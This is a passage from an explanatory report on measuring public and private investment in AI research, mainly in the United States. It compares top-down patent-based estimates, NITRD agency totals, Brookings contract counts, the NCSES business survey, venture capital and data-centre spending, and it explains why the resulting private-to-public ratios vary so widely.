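Differences between countries' coefficients also do not show how accurate the coefficients are. If every coefficient were wrong by the same amount, the spread would not change. If every country had the same coefficient, as with the worldwide patent share that Evas and colleagues used, the band would have zero width, wrongly implying no uncertainty. Nepelski and Sobolewski were more cautious, calling the assumptions linking patents to spending "quite strong" and saying that their estimates came with no measure of precision, such as a confidence interval.

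### The case for the method

Fonteneau and colleagues describe their results as broad estimates, meant to provide an order of magnitude and to show the method's strengths and limitations. They accept that investment may not follow patents one for one, and that this has large implications for the results. They defend the method on the grounds that its assumptions are explicit, the data are open and no more precise alternative exists.

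The study's claim to transparency is fair. It prints its coefficients country by country, so an outsider can recover the €123 billion behind the German figure or notice that Lithuania's figure for AI software exceeds its figure for software. NITRD's self-reported total is harder to check because outsiders mostly cannot see how the agencies decided what counts as AI. The study's method also treats countries alike in principle, and it produces figures for countries that have never counted their AI research.

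The research total for a large economy is perhaps defensible as an order of magnitude. Germany probably invests billions of euros a year in AI research, rather than hundreds of millions or hundreds of billions. The totals are harder to defend for small countries, where a few patents can change the result substantially. The public amounts are also harder to defend, because they contain no information specific to publicly funded AI. Even if no better figure is available, that does not make an estimate accurate enough to judge whether a government has met a target.

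The method is nevertheless becoming part of official monitoring. The European Commission (2026) announced in May that it would use the method in its upcoming AI Observatory, which will track AI development and adoption in the EU. The OECD is considering extending the estimates to more of its members and refining the coefficients. National accounts that identify AI separately are still years away, so these estimates may have few official alternatives until then.

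Fonteneau and colleagues suggest mining large databases of R&D projects and public procurement contracts to calibrate the shares. For publicly funded research, the shares would then be based on what funders pay for instead of a national average of patents and papers.

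## Setting public figures beside private AI investment

Before comparing public with private money, someone has to choose a public figure, and the choice matters a lot. The United States is a good test case because all three methods cover it:

| Method | Year | Amount | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project-level | 2019 | $1.6 billion | AI-related awards from NIH and NSF |
| Self-reported | Fiscal 2023 | $3.2 billion | AI research at agencies in the NITRD programme |
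| Self-reported | Fiscal 2024 | $3.9 billion | The same |
| Top-down | 2023 | €23.4 billion (about $25 billion) | An assumed AI share of R&D investment in three "public" industries |

The 2019 figure is from the OECD's study of grant databases, as cited by ITIF. NITRD's fiscal 2023 total includes $85 million of supplemental funds. The top-down amount is the public part of the estimate by Fonteneau and colleagues, converted at the average 2023 exchange rate.

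### Why the American totals differ

Most of the difference between $1.6 billion and $3.9 billion comes from the choice of agencies. NIH and NSF account for $2.1 billion of NITRD's fiscal 2024 total, and the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and other agencies account for the remaining $1.8 billion. The self-reported figure for NIH and NSF is only about $0.5 billion higher than the project-level figure from five years earlier. NIH's own AI category nearly quadrupled between 2019 and 2023, so a new keyword search for 2024 that again counted whole awards would probably give a much higher total than NITRD's for the same two agencies.

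Official totals for AI funding can differ even for a single agency. NSF's budget request for fiscal 2026 puts its AI funding in 2024 at $636 million, but NITRD's tables put it at $825 million. Under the White House's proposal for 2026, NSF's AI funding would rise 3% from its 2024 level, to $655 million, according to the budget request, but fall 37%, to $517 million, according to NITRD's tables. The budget request shows AI funding falling in the computing directorate but rising in biology (from $20 million to $50 million) and the geosciences. NITRD tracks computing research, so its tables may miss some of the growth in other sciences.

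The top-down estimate is harder to reconcile with the others. It is about eight times NITRD's total for 2023, so a difference in years can't explain the gap. Fonteneau and colleagues say that their broad definition of AI may produce higher figures than other studies. Their "public" industries also include private universities and hospitals. The published figures don't show how much each of these choices adds.

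Total federal research funding provides a rough check. The Congressional Research Service estimates it at $192.2 billion for fiscal 2025, including research buildings and equipment. NITRD's AI estimate for that year is 2.2% of this total. If the top-down figure of $25 billion were all federal money, it would equal 13% of the total, which seems implausibly high for 2023.

### Counting contracts instead of research

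Another widely cited American figure comes from the Brookings Institution, a think tank. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) counted 1,743 new federal contracts between September 2023 and March 2026 with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their descriptions. The government had obligated, or legally committed itself to pay, $7.2 billion under these contracts. Their potential value was $91.8 billion.

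Most of the $91.8 billion in potential value is in contracts that price each order separately. The government will spend less than that total if it orders less than the maximum.

The count also mixes research with procurement. It includes both contracts to develop new algorithms and contracts to supply finished AI software, if their descriptions contain the right words. The industry codes do little to separate the two, because one of the main codes, for professional, scientific and technical services, covers both research laboratories and firms that design computer systems.

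The Brookings count misses research that agencies fund through grants. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes NIH, has AI contracts with a potential value of $138 million over the two and a half years, but NIH alone reported $1.27 billion of AI research to NITRD for fiscal 2024. The Defense Department accounts for 98.9% of the potential value in the Brookings count, but only about a fifth of NITRD's AI total.

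Growth is also easy to overstate because the two editions cover periods of different lengths. Obligations rose from $675 million over about 20 months in the previous edition to $7.2 billion over about 31 months in the new one. The total rose almost elevenfold, but the monthly rate rose only about sevenfold.

The $4.6 billion in the previous edition of the Brookings figures was the total potential value of the contracts, which were not limited to research. Fonteneau and colleagues mistakenly describe it as a rise in AI R&D spending.

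### Asking companies about AI research

The closest private counterpart to NITRD's total comes from a survey by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of NSF. Each year, NCSES and the Census Bureau ask roughly 46,000 companies what they spend on R&D and how much of that goes to particular technologies, including AI. Companies are legally required to respond, but only 71% gave a complete enough response in 2023.

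An early, conservative estimate from NCSES put business AI research at $9 billion, out of more than $160 billion of software R&D, according to *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D*. For comparison, the same post notes that Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $20 billion of R&D of all kinds in 2018. The survey's later figures are much higher:

| Year | AI research ($ billion) | All business R&D ($ billion) | AI share |
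| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 20.6 | 537.6 | 3.8% |
| 2021 | 28.9 | 602.5 | 4.8% |
| 2022 | 37.0 | 691.5 | 5.4% |

The 2022 figures are from NCSES's *Companies with domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*. Companies paid for $33.4 billion of that year's AI research themselves. The other $3.6 billion came from outside the companies, including the federal government. If the Pentagon pays a company to do AI research, the money can appear in both NITRD's total and the company's survey response, so the $33.4 billion, which excludes that money, is the better figure to compare with public spending.

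These figures are less reliable than they look. NCSES flags its 2021 AI total because more than half of the estimate comes from filling in missing answers and reweighting the companies that responded. Some industry figures are also odd. AI research in computer systems design fell from $1.6 billion to $1.4 billion between 2020 and 2022, while total AI research rose by 80%. In the 2023 survey, some companies stopped reporting expenses that didn't meet the definition of R&D. NCSES did not revise the earlier years, so part of the $37.0 billion may not have been R&D.

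Still, the survey offers a useful check on the top-down method. That method puts private AI research in the United States at about $72 billion in 2023, nearly twice the survey's total for 2022. Its estimate of public research is eight times what the agencies reported, so that estimate looks much less reliable than the private one.

### What company accounts leave out

Company accounts are more up to date than surveys. The OECD uses them to track 60 of the world's largest research investors, which account for close to 46% of the R&D reported by the top 2,000. R&D spending by the 60 companies grew by 6% in 2025 after inflation, up from 3% in 2024. It grew by almost 15% in software and computer services and by 7% in computer hardware and electronics. Nvidia, which designs many of the chips used for AI, raised its R&D spending by 43% before inflation, the most of any company in the group.

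AI is probably behind much of this growth, but the tracker does not separate AI research from other research. Companies don't have to report it separately in their accounts, and some don't report R&D at all. Amazon publishes only a broader category of technology spending, so the OECD estimates its R&D from information about its research tax credits. The tracker also cannot assign spending to countries, because a multinational company's accounts combine spending by laboratories around the world.

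The tracker missed almost all of the first wave of AI research. Much of that work took place in start-ups partnered with large technology companies. A large company that buys a stake in a start-up may record the purchase as a financial investment rather than R&D, even if the start-up spends the money on research. The OECD found that the surge in AI research has since appeared in the large companies' own R&D figures.

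### Venture capital

Venture capital is money invested in young companies in return for part-ownership. According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, AI firms worldwide raised $258.7 billion in 2025, or 61% of all venture capital. American firms received $194 billion of that, about three-quarters. The OECD used data from Preqin, a financial data company, and identified AI firms by Preqin's categories and by keywords in company descriptions.

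These amounts measure financing, whereas a research budget or survey measures planned or actual spending on research. A firm that raises $1 billion in December may spend it over the next three years, on researchers but also on sales staff, advertising and offices. The OECD notes that later funding rounds typically pay for expansion into new markets and preparation for a sale or stock market listing. The total includes all the money raised by every firm classified as an AI firm.

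Venture capital is also a poor proxy for research spending because it is much less steady. Investment in AI firms fell by 52% between 2021 and 2023, from $257.3 billion to $123.6 billion, then more than doubled by 2025. In the NCSES survey, American companies' spending on AI research grew by 28% between 2021 and 2022.

A few deals can change a country's total. The five largest in 2025 came to nearly $63 billion, about a quarter of the world total. Three deals worth $6.7 billion made up about half of what British AI firms raised. That is more than the top-down estimate of spending on all British AI research in 2023, public and private.

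Venture capital also includes public and foreign money. Governments can invest through sovereign wealth funds, for example. American AI firms raised $194 billion in 2025, but American investors supplied only $124 billion to AI firms worldwide. The second figure excludes deals whose investors the OECD could not assign to a country.

Even the OECD has made an awkward comparison with these data. In its report on venture capital, it compares AI-related investment in the EU in 2023, "as much as EUR 294 billion", with AI venture capital in the same year and describes the EU figure as about 2.4 times higher. The ratio appears to come from dividing 294 billion euros by 123.6 billion dollars without converting the currency. It also compares the top of an estimated range for the EU with venture capital for the whole world, and the EU figure includes the pay of computing specialists.

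### Data centres and double counting

Spending on data centres is an even worse match for a research budget, because the same computers can train an experimental model one week and answer customers' questions the next. Companies record the purchase as capital spending in either case.

Most capital spending does not support research. NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion* reports that companies that performed or funded R&D in 2023 spent $910 billion on buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets, of which $38 billion (4%) was for domestic research. The share may well be higher for AI data centres, since developing a large model takes so much computing, but companies rarely publish how much of their data-centre spending is for research.

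Adding data-centre spending to research spending can also count the same equipment twice, once when a company buys it and again as it loses value. When a company buys computers for research, NCSES leaves the purchase price out of R&D and counts their annual depreciation instead.

Venture capital makes the double counting worse. Suppose a cloud computing company invests $1 billion in an AI start-up. The start-up spends $600 million of it on renting the cloud company's computers for research, and the cloud company puts that $600 million towards a new data centre. Counting the start-up's funding, its research spending and the data centre separately turns the original $1 billion into $2.2 billion of "AI investment".

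Broader totals for AI spending have even less to do with research. Denford and colleagues cite a projection that worldwide AI spending will reach $2.52 trillion in 2026. That is more than OECD countries spent on all R&D in 2024, so most of it must be for things other than R&D.

### How the ratio changes

All of the following ratios could be described as private AI investment divided by public AI investment in the United States:

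| Private figure | Public figure | Private dollars per public dollar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business survey, companies' own money, 2022: $33.4 billion | Top-down, 2023: $25 billion | 1.3 |
| Top-down, 2023: $72 billion | Top-down, 2023: $25 billion | 2.8 |
| Business survey, companies' own money, 2022: $33.4 billion | NITRD, fiscal 2023: $3.2 billion | 10 |
| Top-down, 2023: $72 billion | NITRD, fiscal 2023: $3.2 billion | 22 |
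| Venture capital, 2025: $194 billion | NITRD, fiscal 2025: $4.2 billion | 46 |
| Venture capital, 2025: $194 billion | NIH and NSF projects, 2019: $1.6 billion | 121 |

The highest ratio, 121, is more than ninety times the lowest, 1.3. Depending on which ratio they choose, someone could argue that government has become irrelevant to AI or that it remains an almost equal partner.

The like-for-like comparison is between private and public research spending within the top-down method, where both figures cover the same year and use the same definitions. The ratio of private to public spending is 2.8. However, the method applies the same AI share to private and public R&D, so the share cancels out, and the same calculation would give 2.8 for any other field of research. The ratio therefore contains no information about AI, and neither do the method's ratios for other economies, which range from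 1.2 in Canada to about 8 in Japan.

For AI, the most informative comparison is probably between the business survey and NITRD. Both rely on organisations' own reports of how much of their research concerns AI, and including only the research that companies fund themselves avoids counting federal contracts twice. The definitions and periods don't match exactly, and both figures involve a good deal of estimation. Still, American companies seem to have spent roughly ten times as much of their own money on AI research in 2022-23 as federal agencies spent. The ratio has probably risen since, given the growth in software companies' R&D.

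### Announced packages

Government announcements can be as hard to compare as private figures, because they often combine research with infrastructure or add up several years of funding. For example, Fonteneau and colleagues cite an estimate that the EU allocated €10 billion to AI projects between 2014 and 2020. Spread over seven years, that is about €1.4 billion a year.

Recent American budget requests show how infrastructure spending can be mistaken for research spending. For fiscal 2026, the White House requested $2.8 billion for AI research across the agencies in NITRD's tables. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested $4.2 billion for a new programme called Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request*. That figure happens to equal NITRD's estimate for all federal AI research in fiscal 2025. A reader comparing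 the two requests could easily conclude that the government planned to increase its AI funding by half, even though the second request is for infrastructure.

But the Pentagon lists the infrastructure request under procurement, separately from its research programmes. Researchers may eventually use the computers, but buying them is not in itself R&D. The programme also had no funding in 2025 or 2026, and the whole $4.2 billion depends on Congress including it in a reconciliation bill, a special budget law passed outside the normal annual process.

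Funding for research programmes can also look erratic from year to year. Federal funding for the National AI Research Institutes, a group of university-based centres led by NSF, was $118.5 million in fiscal 2023 and $69 million in 2024. Most of the fall was in the Department of Agriculture's contribution, which dropped from $40 million to $8 million. That could be a real cut, but the same pattern would appear if the department recorded several years of funding in 2023.
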